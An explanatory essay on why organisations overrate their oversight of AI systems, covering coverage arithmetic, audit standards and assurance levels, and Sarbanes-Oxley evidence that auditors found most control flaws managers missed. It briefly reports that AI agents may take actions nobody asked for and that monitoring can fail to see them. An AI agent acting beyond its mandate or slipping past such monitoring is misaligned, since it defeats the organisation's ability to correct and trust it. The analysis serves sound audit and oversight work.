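# Why organisations overrate their own oversight of AI systems and how to audit those claims

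## What does an organisation claim when it says it oversees its AI?

AI oversight means finding out what an organisation's AI systems are doing, and stepping in when the systems, or the people using them, do something the organisation does not want. It usually starts with an inventory, the organisation's own list of the AI systems it uses. Next comes monitoring, in which software or people collect records of what those systems do and check them for problems. Organisations make claims about this work to their customers, regulators and boards, typically something like "we monitor 98 per cent of our AI activity".

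A claim like that is a self-assessment, which is an organisation's judgement of its own controls. A control is any procedure meant to prevent or catch an error or violation. Accountants are familiar with such claims because managers of listed companies report on their own financial controls, and much of the vocabulary for testing them comes from accounting. Nobody can judge the claim about AI without knowing which AI it refers to and what the 98 per cent is a percentage of.

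### Staff tools and the organisation's own agents

"Our AI" can mean the tools that staff use, such as a chatbot for drafting letters or a transcription app that somebody installed on a phone. It can also mean AI that the organisation runs, such as a product for customers or an AI agent. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, taking actions such as editing files or sending messages. The two kinds of AI carry different risks. An employee may paste confidential records into a service the employer has no contract with, and an agent may do something that nobody asked it to do.

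Unapproved AI use by staff, often called shadow AI, and unseen activity by AI agents both came up at three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) categorises the problems they raised. It reports that employees who have an authorised tool may still take certain queries to a personal account, and quotes the difficulty of "not knowing who's using what systems where". It also reports that unanticipated activity by agents is hard to see, partly because the field has no mature, standard way of giving each agent an identifier that links it to its actions.

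An organisation can oversee its own AI agents well and its staff's use of AI tools badly, or the reverse. A bank that logs every step its agents take may have no idea how many of its lawyers use a chatbot on their own phones. It is often hard to get any record of what staff do with AI tools, while agents that run on the organisation's own servers may produce so many records that the hard part is reading them.

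### Coverage is a fraction

Monitoring coverage is the share of an organisation's AI systems or AI activity that its monitoring reaches:

coverage = AI activity that monitoring reaches ÷ all AI activity in the organisation

The denominator of this fraction should be the full population of AI systems, known and unknown. An organisation cannot count the systems it does not know about, so the easy course is to use its inventory as the denominator instead. Suppose the inventory holds a share *k* of the population, and monitoring reaches a share *c* of the inventory and nothing outside it. The organisation reports *c*, but true coverage is *c* × *k*. If the inventory lists half the systems and monitoring reaches 95 per cent of those, true coverage is 47.5 per cent.

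A company that searches hard for unapproved AI use will therefore report lower coverage than if it had never looked, because it adds the unmonitored systems it finds to its list.

An organisation can also shrink the denominator of its coverage figure in less obvious ways. It has to decide whether to count pilots, contractors and subsidiaries, and whether to count the AI features that a supplier switches on inside software the organisation already owns. Participants at the workshops complained about these features. The figure also depends on the unit being counted. If a firm monitors its one heavily used chatbot and ignores nine small tools, it covers a tenth of its systems but perhaps nearly all of its conversations, and it may report whichever figure it likes.

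NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), written for security teams in general, sensibly recommends that each measure come with its formula and a statement of what it includes and excludes. Readers can then "distinguish the total risk from the risks currently being measured", which they can't do from a percentage alone.

The numerator of a coverage claim can be stretched just as easily, because "monitoring" has no fixed meaning. Rao and colleagues define it as any type of measurement, including data collection, which is reasonable for a survey of a whole field. But a company using that definition in a coverage claim could count logs that nobody opens, or count a system as monitored when a reviewer reads one conversation in a thousand.

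*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside checks on the companies that build the most capable models. It describes a related error, "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and readers take the result as true of the whole company. AI developers also have internal research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the flagship system can be correct and still mislead people about the rest.

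### From knowing to acting

Even an honest fraction with the right bottom measures only part of oversight. For an organisation to oversee an activity, five things must all hold:

1. The organisation knows that the activity exists.
2. Records of it reach the monitoring system.
3. A person or a program examines those records.
4. The examiner recognises a problem when there is one.
5. Someone acts on the problem, soon enough to matter.

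Each condition depends on the ones above it, so small losses multiply. If each holds 95 per cent of the time when the earlier ones hold, someone acts on about 77 per cent of problems. A coverage figure usually measures only whether records arrive. NIST similarly distinguishes implementation measures, such as the percentage of systems with an approved security plan, from effectiveness measures, which assess whether the controls achieve their intended results.

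An organisation could report very high coverage and still fail the later conditions. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Rao and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring.

A burglary shows how easily listeners assume steps that a claim of oversight leaves out. In October 2025 thieves cut their way into the Apollo Gallery of the Louvre and left with crown jewels worth about $102 million. *Louvre robbery would have been foiled if police had been alerted* (Soufi Burridge and Shalvey, 2025) reports evidence to the French Senate that a camera inside the gallery was filming the spot where they broke in. Nobody was watching that feed. The control room had too few screens to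 show every camera at once, and a security audit had pointed out the shortage earlier that year. Staff did not zoom in until about four minutes after the robbery began, when it was nearly over. The police then went to the wrong place first, as Newsday (2025) reported from the same inquiry. The head of the inquiry thought that guards or police could have caught the thieves with about 30 seconds more.

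Suppose a visitor had asked the week before whether a camera covered that window. "Yes" would have been true, but the visitor would probably have heard it as a promise that somebody would respond if an intruder came through the window. The answer was only about where pictures went (the second condition), not what people would do (the fifth). "We monitor 98 per cent of our AI activity" is easily misunderstood in the same way, even when nobody is lying.

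### Good on paper, good in practice

Auditors test a control's design separately from its operation, and this distinction carries over to AI quite easily. The US standard for auditing financial controls is *AS 2201*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. To test design under this standard, the auditor assumes that competent people operate the control exactly as prescribed and works out whether it would then prevent or catch a serious error. To test operation, the auditor finds out whether people do run it that way and whether they have the authority and skill to do so.

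Suppose a firm uses a filter to flag any customer account number that an employee types into a chatbot, and requires an analyst to review every flag within a day. If the filter reads only text but employees can upload screenshots, the design is bad, however diligent the analyst is. If the filter does read screenshots but the analyst stopped opening the flags in March, the design is fine but the operation has failed. A policy document can reveal only the design fault.

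The PCAOB ranks the methods auditors use to test controls, from weakest evidence to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again themselves. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. By that standard, a survey in which executives say they monitor their AI is the weakest kind of evidence, though it has some value.

A clean record is also weak evidence that oversight works. Financial auditors judge the severity of a flaw by whether the controls could plausibly miss an error, whether or not one has occurred. The same reasoning applies to AI monitoring, because a monitor that detects nothing will also report no incidents. However, auditors can still count a control as effective if it lapses occasionally.

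### Who claims, who tests, who reads

People use "audit" loosely for almost any check. Four arrangements are worth keeping apart.

| | Who makes the claim | Who tests it | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The managers responsible | The same managers, or their staff | Managers and the board; outsiders if the organisation publishes it |
| Internal audit | The managers responsible | Employees in a separate audit team | Managers and the board; seldom outsiders |
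| Outside audit | The organisation, or the auditor who does the measuring | An independent auditor | Whoever the terms of the audit allow |
| Attestation | The organisation, usually in a written statement | An independent examiner, who gives a formal opinion on that statement | The outsiders who are to rely on it, such as customers or regulators |

Internal auditors are employees, but testing is their job, and the PCAOB expects them to be more competent and objective at it than other staff. It lets outside auditors use their work to the extent that they are competent and objective, though outside auditors should not use the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public and other outside parties do not regard internal AI audits as credible or independent, because organisations carry them out in different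 ways and rarely share the results.

Attestation is a form of outside audit in which the examiner starts from somebody else's measurement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for examining claims other than past financial accounts, contrasts attestation with a "direct engagement", in which the examiner does the measuring. In both cases, the examiner judges against criteria, the benchmarks that define a correct measurement.

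The accuracy of a coverage claim depends heavily on those criteria. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, so if the criteria define the population as all AI activity in the organisation, leaving out the unapproved tools makes the coverage figure wrong, and the examiner should object. If they define it as the systems in the inventory, the organisation has omitted nothing, and the examiner can truthfully confirm the figure even if it leaves out half the AI the organisation uses.

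The word "attestation" can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues list "attestations about training processes" among the things auditors typically receive from an AI company. These are the company's own assurances, which an attestation in the accountants' sense would test.

### How sure is the examiner?

Two independent examiners can both find nothing wrong with the same claim yet give readers very different grounds for confidence. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the examiner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still meaningfully increase the reader's confidence.

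*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains that reasonable assurance leads to a positively worded conclusion. For a coverage claim, that might be "in our opinion, the company's figure is correct in all important respects". Limited assurance leads to a negatively worded one, such as "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the figure is seriously wrong". The second statement is more reassuring if the examiner looked hard for errors. Even the first is no guarantee, because the risk of error never falls to zero.

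Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from barely more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable assurance, according to *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* by FRAS Canada, the body that supports Canada's accounting and auditing standard-setters. The examiner's report therefore has to summarise the procedures, and that summary deserves more attention than the conclusion. Many readers presumably skip it, because the distinction between limited and reasonable assurance is often poorly understood, as the accountants' body ICAEW concedes in *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024).

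Brundage and colleagues adapt the idea to AI developers with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they also call limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, with some non-public information, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next level takes at least months and adds internal documents, staff interviews across several departments and a look at the company's wider practices. At the third, auditors work with the company for several years and may examine any area of concern, and at the fourth they aim to detect active deception. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Their levels measure breadth as well as certainty, and breadth matters for claims about coverage. An auditor who has examined only one system, however carefully, cannot confirm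 a figure for "our AI activity", because that figure covers the whole organisation.

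## How much do managers miss when they assess their own financial controls?

The only way to measure how much a self-assessment misses is to have someone independent examine the same controls at about the same time. Since late 2004, the law has required both managers and independent auditors to examine the financial controls of larger US listed companies, so researchers can compare their findings.

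### One set of controls, two reports

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404(a) requires managers to state in each annual report whether the company's financial controls were effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the firm that audits the accounts to attest to that assessment. The PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* rejects some people's argument that auditors need only review how managers made the assessment, because another section of the Act requires auditors to report findings from their own tests.

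Companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) above $75 million had to comply first, for financial years ending after 15 November 2004. Congress later exempted companies below that size from part (b), but not from part (a).

Far fewer companies may soon need an attestation. In *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, proposed requiring one only from companies that have a float of at least $2 billion and have filed reports for five years. These make up about 19 per cent of public companies and hold 93.5 per cent of the total float. Managers of the other companies would still have to report on their own controls where the rules now require it, according to BDO's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status and Extend Disclosure and Reporting Accommodations*. Investors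 in those companies would have no attestation to compare with the managers' self-assessment.

### Three grades of flaw

Managers and auditors sort the flaws they find by how likely each is to let an error through and how large that error could be. The table simplifies the definitions in force when the first audited reports came out. It draws on Grafenstine's (2011) testimony to Congress and Ge and McVay's (2005) *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*.

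| | What it means | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or catch errors in the accounts in time | Managers |
| Significant deficiency | There is more than a remote chance that the controls will miss an error that is more than inconsequential | The board's audit committee and the outside auditor |
| Material weakness | There is more than a remote chance that the controls will miss a material error, roughly one big enough to matter to investors | The public |

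In the PCAOB guide's example of a possible material weakness, the employee who earns commission on a sale also approves the loan agreement and reconciles the bank account. In 2007 the SEC adopted a definition of material weakness that refers to "a reasonable possibility" of a material error instead of "more than a remote likelihood".

Managers can't call their financial controls effective if there is even one material weakness. Lesser flaws don't prevent this unless they combine into a material weakness, so a company can have dozens of deficiencies and still report that its controls are effective. The assessment also applies only to the last day of the financial year. If managers find a material weakness in June and fix it by December, they may report that the controls are effective, although they should consider whether to disclose what happened.

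### What managers may rely on

The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) gives managers a lot of discretion in how they assess their controls. They need to look at only enough controls to address the risk of a material error. If either of two controls would adequately address that risk, managers may choose the one that is easier to gather evidence about.

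Some of managers' evidence about whether a control works comes from direct tests, which highly objective people carry out periodically. The rest comes from ongoing monitoring, which includes self-assessment by the people who operate the control. Where managers judge the risk to be low, they may decide that monitoring is sufficient and skip direct testing. In a small company, a manager's daily contact with the work may be enough. For example, a finance director who supervises the two people paying invoices may already know whether they follow the procedure.

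The SEC told managers that an assessment generally provides less evidence when the assessor also operates the control, because that person is less objective. It expected direct tests or more objective assessors where the risk is high, and warned that daily contact with controls would generally not be enough in a company with several layers of management. But managers also decide which risks are high, so a manager who wrongly believes an area is safe can choose the kind of evidence least likely to correct the mistake.

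Auditors work under stricter rules than managers and are not allowed to rely only on asking people about a control. The SEC explicitly allowed the two groups to test in different ways. When they disagree about a control, one may have examined it much more carefully than the other.

### Auditors found about three quarters

Public filings are a poor source for measuring what managers miss, because they disclose only material weaknesses and rarely show who found them. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham of Bentley University instead used private data from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005 in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011). The data covered lesser deficiencies as well as material weaknesses, and recorded whether the auditor or the client had detected each one.

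Auditors detected about three quarters of the deficiencies that companies had not corrected by year end. Bentley University's *Why We Need Independent Auditors* reports 72 per cent. The *Statement of Joseph V. Carcello* (2012), testimony to a House subcommittee by an accounting professor at the University of Tennessee, reports about 75 per cent for companies with revenues of $1 billion or less.

Auditors mostly found these flaws by testing the controls, for example by checking whether a manager approves each large payment. They found fewer through substantive tests, which check the figures in the accounts directly. Auditors had always checked the figures, but a company can get its figures right in a year when a control has stopped working, so an auditor who checks only the figures may not notice the failure.

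Managers also tended to rate the flaws they did find as less severe than auditors did, and Carcello reports that auditors frequently overrode those ratings. If a manager rates a flaw as a significant deficiency and the auditor calls it a material weakness, the company has to disclose it publicly.

Some of these disagreements must have been honest. According to the PCAOB's guide, companies and auditors both had difficulty applying the definitions in the first year, and phrases like "more than inconsequential" are hard to apply consistently. But confusion alone should have made managers too harsh about as often as too lenient. Auditors' ratings can be wrong too. Ge and McVay suggest that large audit firms may search for weaknesses more diligently because they face greater legal liability, and the same worry could make an auditor rate a borderline flaw severely.

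Carcello also reports that the auditors' tests uncovered a significant share of the deficiencies in controls over revenue, the account that companies most often misstate when they commit fraud, and in the "control environment". The control environment includes the ethics and operating style of senior managers and the board's supervision of them. Managers who assess it are largely assessing themselves, so it is not very surprising that outsiders noticed problems there.

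### The flaws that managers had already fixed

The figure of three quarters leaves out every deficiency that a company corrected before year end. This serious omission probably favours the auditors. Managers can test controls all year, while auditors do much of their work towards the end of it, so companies have more time to fix the flaws that managers find. If a company's managers found and fixed 90 flaws by October, and its auditors found 10 more in December, it would appear in the data as a company where auditors detected everything.

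In a later paper, Graham and Bedard (2013) put the corrected deficiencies at about a quarter of all those detected, which allows a rough bound on the share that auditors found. Of every 100 deficiencies detected, companies fixed about 25 before year end and left 75. Auditors found 72 to 75 per cent of those 75, or roughly 55. We don't know who found the 25 that companies fixed.

| Who found the 25 that companies fixed | Auditors' share of all 100 | Managers' share of all 100 |
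|---|---|---|
| Managers found every one | about 55 | about 45 |
| The same split as for the unfixed ones | about 73 | about 27 |
| Auditors found every one | about 80 | about 20 |

Even on the assumption most favourable to managers, auditors found more than half of the detected deficiencies. The calculation is only illustrative, because it combines results from two papers as if they described the same companies. It is also fairly sensitive to the share of deficiencies that companies fixed. If companies fix a share *r* of the detected deficiencies and auditors find a share *d* of the rest, auditors find at least *d* × (1 − *r*) of the total. With *d* at 75 per cent, that minimum falls to one half when *r* reaches a third.

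The true figure is probably higher than the minimum. Companies had a strong reason to fix any material weakness before year end, whoever found it, because they could then report effective controls. Auditors probably found some of the 25.

All these shares are also limited, much like an AI inventory, because they are calculated only from deficiencies that somebody detected. Auditors overlook weaknesses too, as *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?* documents from PCAOB inspection data, and a flaw that both managers and auditors missed is left out of the count. Managers must therefore have found a smaller share of all the flaws that existed than of the flaws detected, but the data don't show how much smaller. A count of deficiencies also doesn't measure how much damage the missed ones could have done.

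### Were managers leaving the work to the auditors?

Managers may have been able to find more problems than they did. They knew that auditors would test the controls anyway, and some may have seen little point in paying for the same search twice. If so, the three-quarters figure partly reflects a division of labour. Bedard and Graham instead thought the low detection rate was important because "clients are aware that auditors will soon follow with their own tests", which should have made managers keen to find the problems first.

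Neither reading can be ruled out, but companies did spend heavily on their own work. According to the PCAOB's guide, the first year cost an average of about $4.36 million per company, of which about $1.30 million went to the outside auditors and roughly $3.06 million to the company's own staff and resources and to things like consultants and software. These averages cover larger companies than the ones Bedard and Graham examined, and a lot of the money went on documenting controls and repairing long-standing flaws. Still, managers who meant to leave everything to the auditors are unlikely to have spent more than twice what the auditors charged.

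Managers may miss weaknesses in their controls more from lack of skill than from lack of effort. Ge and McVay examined material weaknesses that companies had disclosed before the audits began, and found that most stemmed from too few resources for accounting. Companies commonly blamed a lack of qualified accounting staff. A finance department that doesn't know how to account for a complicated contract will probably also fail to notice that its procedure for doing so is wrong.

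### The source of the data, and its age

The data came from audit firms, which earn money by testing controls and so have an interest in research that finds auditors indispensable. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that US firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that the SEC's plans threaten. Audit firms also keep the records of who "detected" each flaw. If a company's accountant mentions a doubt about a procedure and the auditor then tests it and confirms the flaw, the firm may well credit its own staff.

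The people praising the study aren't disinterested either. Bentley University was promoting its own researchers, and Carcello, who called their work the most compelling evidence on the value of auditor reporting, held a professorship named partly after the audit firm Ernst & Young. None of this shows the figure is wrong. Generous record-keeping could easily shift it by a few percentage points, but it would take a lot to turn an even split into three to one.

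The age of the data is a more serious limitation. In 2004 and 2005 managers were doing these assessments for the first time, without the guidance the SEC published in 2007. According to the PCAOB's guide, financial controls had not been a high priority for companies or their auditors before Section 404, and the early costs were largely "deferred maintenance". Companies therefore probably had many weaknesses in their controls, and inexperienced managers were likely to miss many of them. Managers may have improved with practice. Auditors were also new to the work, but a firm with many clients gains experience faster than a company that assesses only itself.

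The range Carcello describes also excludes larger companies, which are more likely to employ internal auditors. The Journal of Accountancy reports that smaller companies disclosed a disproportionate number of control deficiencies in each of the first two years. The three-quarters figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the managers of a giant bank would miss.

Later statistics on published reports can't show whether managers have become better at detecting control problems. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*, managers found controls ineffective in 23.7 per cent of their reports for the financial year 2021, while auditors did so in 5.8 per cent of their assessments. But the managers' reports include many from small or newly listed companies that don't need an auditor's attestation, and such companies tend to have more control problems, so the gap doesn't show that managers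 are stricter. Learning who detects what today would require repeating Bedard and Graham's count with current audit records.

### When only managers certified the controls

If managers missed flaws mainly because auditors were about to look for them, they should have done better when no auditor was coming. Section 302 of the same Act allows a rough test of this. Since August 2002, it has required a company's top executives to certify, in quarterly and annual reports, that they have given their conclusions about the company's controls, but no auditor had to attest to those conclusions. Ge and McVay note that executives who knowingly certify a false report risk a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

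Executives disclosed few control weaknesses before audited reports began. Ge and McVay identified 261 companies that reported at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004. In the first year of audited reports alone, 586 companies reported ineffective controls, according to a study by the compliance firm Lord & Benoit. Only 1 in 12 of these companies had reported ineffective controls under Section 302 the year before, and only 1 in 8 did so in the quarter just before the audited report. Governance Intelligence's *control issues* gives the counts as 47 and 75.

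Managers do better on a more lenient measure, but still not well. Hermanson and Ye (2009), in *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses Provide Early Warning?*, studied 451 companies whose first audited report was adverse. They counted a company as having given a warning if it had disclosed any of the deficiencies at any time during the financial year, and found that only 27 per cent had.

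Part of the gap has legitimate causes. Section 302 certifications concern "disclosure controls", the procedures for getting information into a company's public reports, which only partly overlap with financial controls. Compliance Week describes a company that admitted its disclosure controls were ineffective after overstating its revenues and expenses by $511 million, then declared two paragraphs later that its financial controls were fine. A weakness can also arise between one report and the next. The figures also measure only what executives disclosed, and executives had reasons to disclose less than they knew. Bedard and Graham's records come closer to showing what managers had found.

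The auditors' share of the jump is harder to determine. In late 2004, managers had to start carrying out a full assessment under Section 404(a) at the same time as auditors had to start testing the controls under Section 404(b). Managers who looked properly for the first time could have found many of the weaknesses without auditors.

An SEC staff review of earlier research, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy, found that companies were more likely to disclose material weaknesses under Section 302 in the fourth quarter, when auditors were most often on site. That alone proves little, because managers also do their own year-end checks then. But disclosure was also more likely when the audit firm or its local office already had experience of Section 404 audits. Managers' own diligence doesn't easily explain that pattern, which suggests that the auditors' presence affected even reports they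 did not have to attest to.

However, managers will evidently admit to many problems when the law makes them carry out a formal assessment, even if no auditor reviews it. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that Lord & Benoit examined the first such assessments from 3,321 smaller companies, and only 65 per cent said that their controls were effective. Lord & Benoit suspected that still fewer companies would have passed if auditors had reviewed the reports.

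## What changed when outside auditors had to check those controls?

Auditors found many weaknesses that managers had missed, but their work is worth paying for only if it improves companies' controls or gives investors more accurate reports. To measure any improvement, researchers must estimate how the same companies would have fared without an attestation, which they can do because the law exempts companies below a certain size.

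### Either side of $75 million

For most of the law's history, a company needed an attestation if its public float was $75 million or more. Companies just above and just below that threshold are otherwise much alike, so if their controls consistently differ, the attestation is a plausible reason. Comparing all companies with an attestation to all those without one would mostly compare big companies with small ones.

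Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. Researchers plot an outcome, such as audit fees, against public float. They then draw one trend line through the companies below $75 million and another through those above. Both lines slope upwards, because larger companies pay higher fees anyway. If the attestation adds nothing to fees, the lines should meet at $75 million. If there is a jump, its height is the estimated effect:

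effect of the requirement = expected outcome just above the threshold − expected outcome just below it

The method works only if companies can't choose which side of the threshold they fall on. If companies with weak controls kept their float just below $75 million to avoid an audit of those controls, attestation would look more beneficial than it is. The SEC cites work by Dhammika Dharmapala, who found that companies did bunch just below the threshold from 2003 to 2009 but hardly did so from 2010 to 2015. The early comparisons are therefore less trustworthy than the later ones.

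The requirements for companies below the threshold also changed. Until December 2007 they needed neither an attestation nor a management report, so a jump in those years reflects the combined effect of both. Since then their managers have had to report too, which leaves the attestation as the main difference. Mid-sized foreign companies offered a slightly earlier test of the attestation's effect because, according to Audit Analytics, their managers had to report on controls from July 2006, a year before their auditors did.

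Any jump at $75 million describes companies of roughly that size, and says little about a giant bank.

### Better controls at first

Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared small companies on either side of the threshold in the first years of the rules. Compliance was expensive and raised audit fees substantially. It also led companies to report more conservative earnings, meaning that managers made less use of the leeway in accounting rules to inflate profits. Investors could therefore trust the figures more, but Iliev concluded that compliance on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

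The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), cites a study of companies that first needed an attestation between 2004 and 2007. Their audit fees rose by more than 50 per cent in the year they first needed one, compared with about 8 per cent at companies that already had one.

Share prices suggest that investors in the smallest companies thought the requirement cost more than it was worth. The SEC describes a 2007 study in which Ivy Zhang examined what happened when regulators postponed the requirement. Small companies given a longer postponement gained 1.3 per cent in market value over those given a shorter one. The median small company in the sample was worth $22 million, so the gain comes to about $290,000. Zhang found no significant difference among larger companies, which had a median value of $509 million.

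Investors did value an auditor's approval when they had reason to doubt the company. Another study that the SEC cites, by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and others, followed companies that had disclosed control deficiencies and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. The return investors demanded for holding the shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of that opinion. Companies that had never disclosed a problem can't expect a similar drop.

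*Have the Effects of SOX Section 404(b) Compliance Changed Over Time?*, summarised on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that companies with attestations had better controls only in the early years. Supporters of attestation had expected its benefits to grow relative to its costs as companies finished the expensive work of setting up their controls and auditors got better at testing them.

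The benefit could have faded for harmless reasons. A company that has assigned approving and making payments to different employees may keep doing so without much checking. Exempt companies may also have caught up. The SEC notes that even in an ordinary audit of the accounts, auditors now have to consider controls when they assess where errors are likely. But the benefit could also have faded because the audits of controls became weaker. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard for these audits with one that, according to GAO, required fewer procedures.

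Organisations have overseen AI for much less time than they have kept accounts, so the early results from outside audits of accounting controls are probably a better guide than the later ones to what outside checks would do for AI oversight. But the early results are also harder to interpret.

### What exempt companies failed to disclose

An exempt company saves an audit fee, but it may also wrongly report that its controls are effective. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) puts a dollar value on both effects for 2007 to 2014.

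The study estimated the savings by comparing how audit fees changed at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014, as Free Writings (2018) describes. This comparison removes fee increases that affected both groups, leaving a rough price for attestation. The SEC, citing the same study, puts that price at an average of $73,165 a year for companies worth less than $300 million. Exempt companies together saved an estimated $388 million.

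The costs were harder to estimate, because no public record lists the weaknesses that companies failed to disclose. Ge and colleagues calculated that companies that misreported their controls, and so did not fix them, lost $719 million in operating performance. They also calculated that investors were slow to mark down these companies' shares, which delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

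Much of the $935 million moves from one group of investors to another, because when a share price falls late, people who sell in the meantime gain what the buyers lose. It would therefore be a mistake to add that sum to the $719 million in lost performance, which is a real cost to the companies and nearly twice the savings in fees.

That margin is less secure than it looks, because attestation costs companies more than the fee. Staff have to find documents and answer the auditors' questions, and some companies hire consultants. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees by $500,000 and its internal costs by another $400,000. If all exempt companies had saved on fees and internal costs in the same proportion, their total savings would have been about $700 million, almost the same as the lost performance. This is only one company's projection, and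 some of the $400,000 was for one-time expenses, but internal costs could easily erase the margin.

Attestation would also have recovered only part of the $719 million, since auditors would have missed some of the weaknesses. But the savings and losses go to different people. Every exempt company saves the fee, while the losses fall on the shareholders of companies that misreport, who have no way of knowing that they own shares in one.

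### Can managers do as well with an ordinary audit?

Exempt companies still have independent auditors for their accounts, and their managers still have to report on controls. According to Chen, Didia and Li's *Does management have incentives to disclose their internal control weaknesses*, Kinney and Shepardson (2011) compared companies that had both a management report and an attestation with companies that had only the management report, and found no significant difference in how often they disclosed material weaknesses. Kinney and Shepardson concluded that a management report with an ordinary financial audit might be a cheaper alternative to attestation.

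This is some evidence against the view that managers are very bad at judging their own controls. If attestation revealed many weaknesses that managers would otherwise have missed or hidden, companies with attestations should have disclosed more of them. But the comparison depends on how similar the two groups were. Smaller companies tend to have weaker controls, so if they disclose weaknesses only as often as larger ones, they may be leaving more undisclosed.

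The ordinary annual audit also affects the result, because managers who have to explain their accounts to an independent accountant are not really assessing themselves alone, even if nobody attests to their controls. Claims about AI monitoring usually have no such audit behind them.

Fan, Li and Raghunandan (2017), whom Chen and colleagues also summarise, found that the rate of material misstatements fell more at companies with only a management report than at companies with attestations. However, companies that start with more errors have more room to improve. SEC figures that GAO reproduces avoid that problem by giving the level of errors rather than the change. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5 per cent of exempt companies a year had to correct a material error in accounts they had already published, compared with 2.7 per cent of companies in the next size group up, which needed attestations.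 These figures exclude "emerging growth companies", mostly young businesses with a temporary exemption, of which 4 per cent made such corrections. A low correction rate can also mean that errors went unnoticed.

A more recent test came in 2020, when the SEC exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million from having auditors attest to their controls, though managers still had to assess them (SEC, 2020). *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (Schmardebeck et al., 2024) compared changes at these companies with changes at companies that still needed attestations, a method called difference in differences that removes trends affecting both groups. The newly exempt companies rarely chose to keep paying for an attestation. According to the SEC, their managers disclosed material weaknesses about as often as before, relative to the other group. The quality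 of their accounts did not fall measurably either.

However, controls may take years to deteriorate. Auditors had recently tested the newly exempt companies' controls, which is why the SEC, in discussing its latest proposal, expects any effect of an exemption to be gradual. The result suggests that attestation can stop for a few years without obvious harm. It doesn't show what would have happened at companies whose controls auditors had never tested.

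Chen and colleagues argue instead that managers lose the incentive to disclose weaknesses when no auditor is checking. In their data, exempt companies filed 1,685 reports disclosing weaknesses in 2013 and 1,293 in 2017, while the number from companies with attestations barely changed. But about three quarters of that drop came from exempt companies filing fewer reports overall. The share of their reports that disclosed a weakness fell only from 37.5 to 34.9 per cent. More than a third of these managers still admitted that their controls were ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had no incentive to do so.

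First attestations give a better reason to worry about exempt companies. According to Audit Analytics, 28.4 per cent of companies receiving their first attestation in the financial year 2021 had ineffective controls, compared with 5.8 per cent of all companies with attestations. In nearly every year since 2004, at least a tenth of first attestations have been adverse. Managers at some of these companies may already have known about the problems and disclosed them. Even so, it is evidently common for companies to reach the end of an exemption with controls that don't work.

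### Weaknesses that auditors missed

When a company restates its accounts, it admits that it published an error, and a material error usually means that some control failed. Researchers can therefore check whether anyone had reported the weakness in time. Calvin (2017), in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk*, reports Rice and Weber's (2012) finding that in most cases the company had not disclosed a material weakness during the period when its accounts were wrong.

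GAO describes a similar study from 2023. Among companies that later restated their accounts, 34 per cent had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Auditors had given the other 66 per cent a favourable opinion and revised it only after the problem became public.

The two-thirds figure covers only companies that restated their accounts, so it doesn't show that auditors miss two thirds of all weaknesses. If an auditor finds a weakness and the company repairs it, there may never be an error to correct, and the case won't appear in the sample. But restatements are the cases investors most want to be warned about, and they received no warning in two thirds of them.

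Calvin's analysis of 8,648 annual reports from 2004 to 2013 suggests that many control weaknesses are discovered late. For companies that restated their accounts, Calvin checked whether auditors had reported a weakness in the part that turned out to be wrong.

| When auditors reported a weakness in the same area as the error | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The same year | 3.5 to 4% |
| One year later | 15 to 23% |
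| Two years later | 9% |
| Three years later | 6.5% |
| Not within three years | about 66% |

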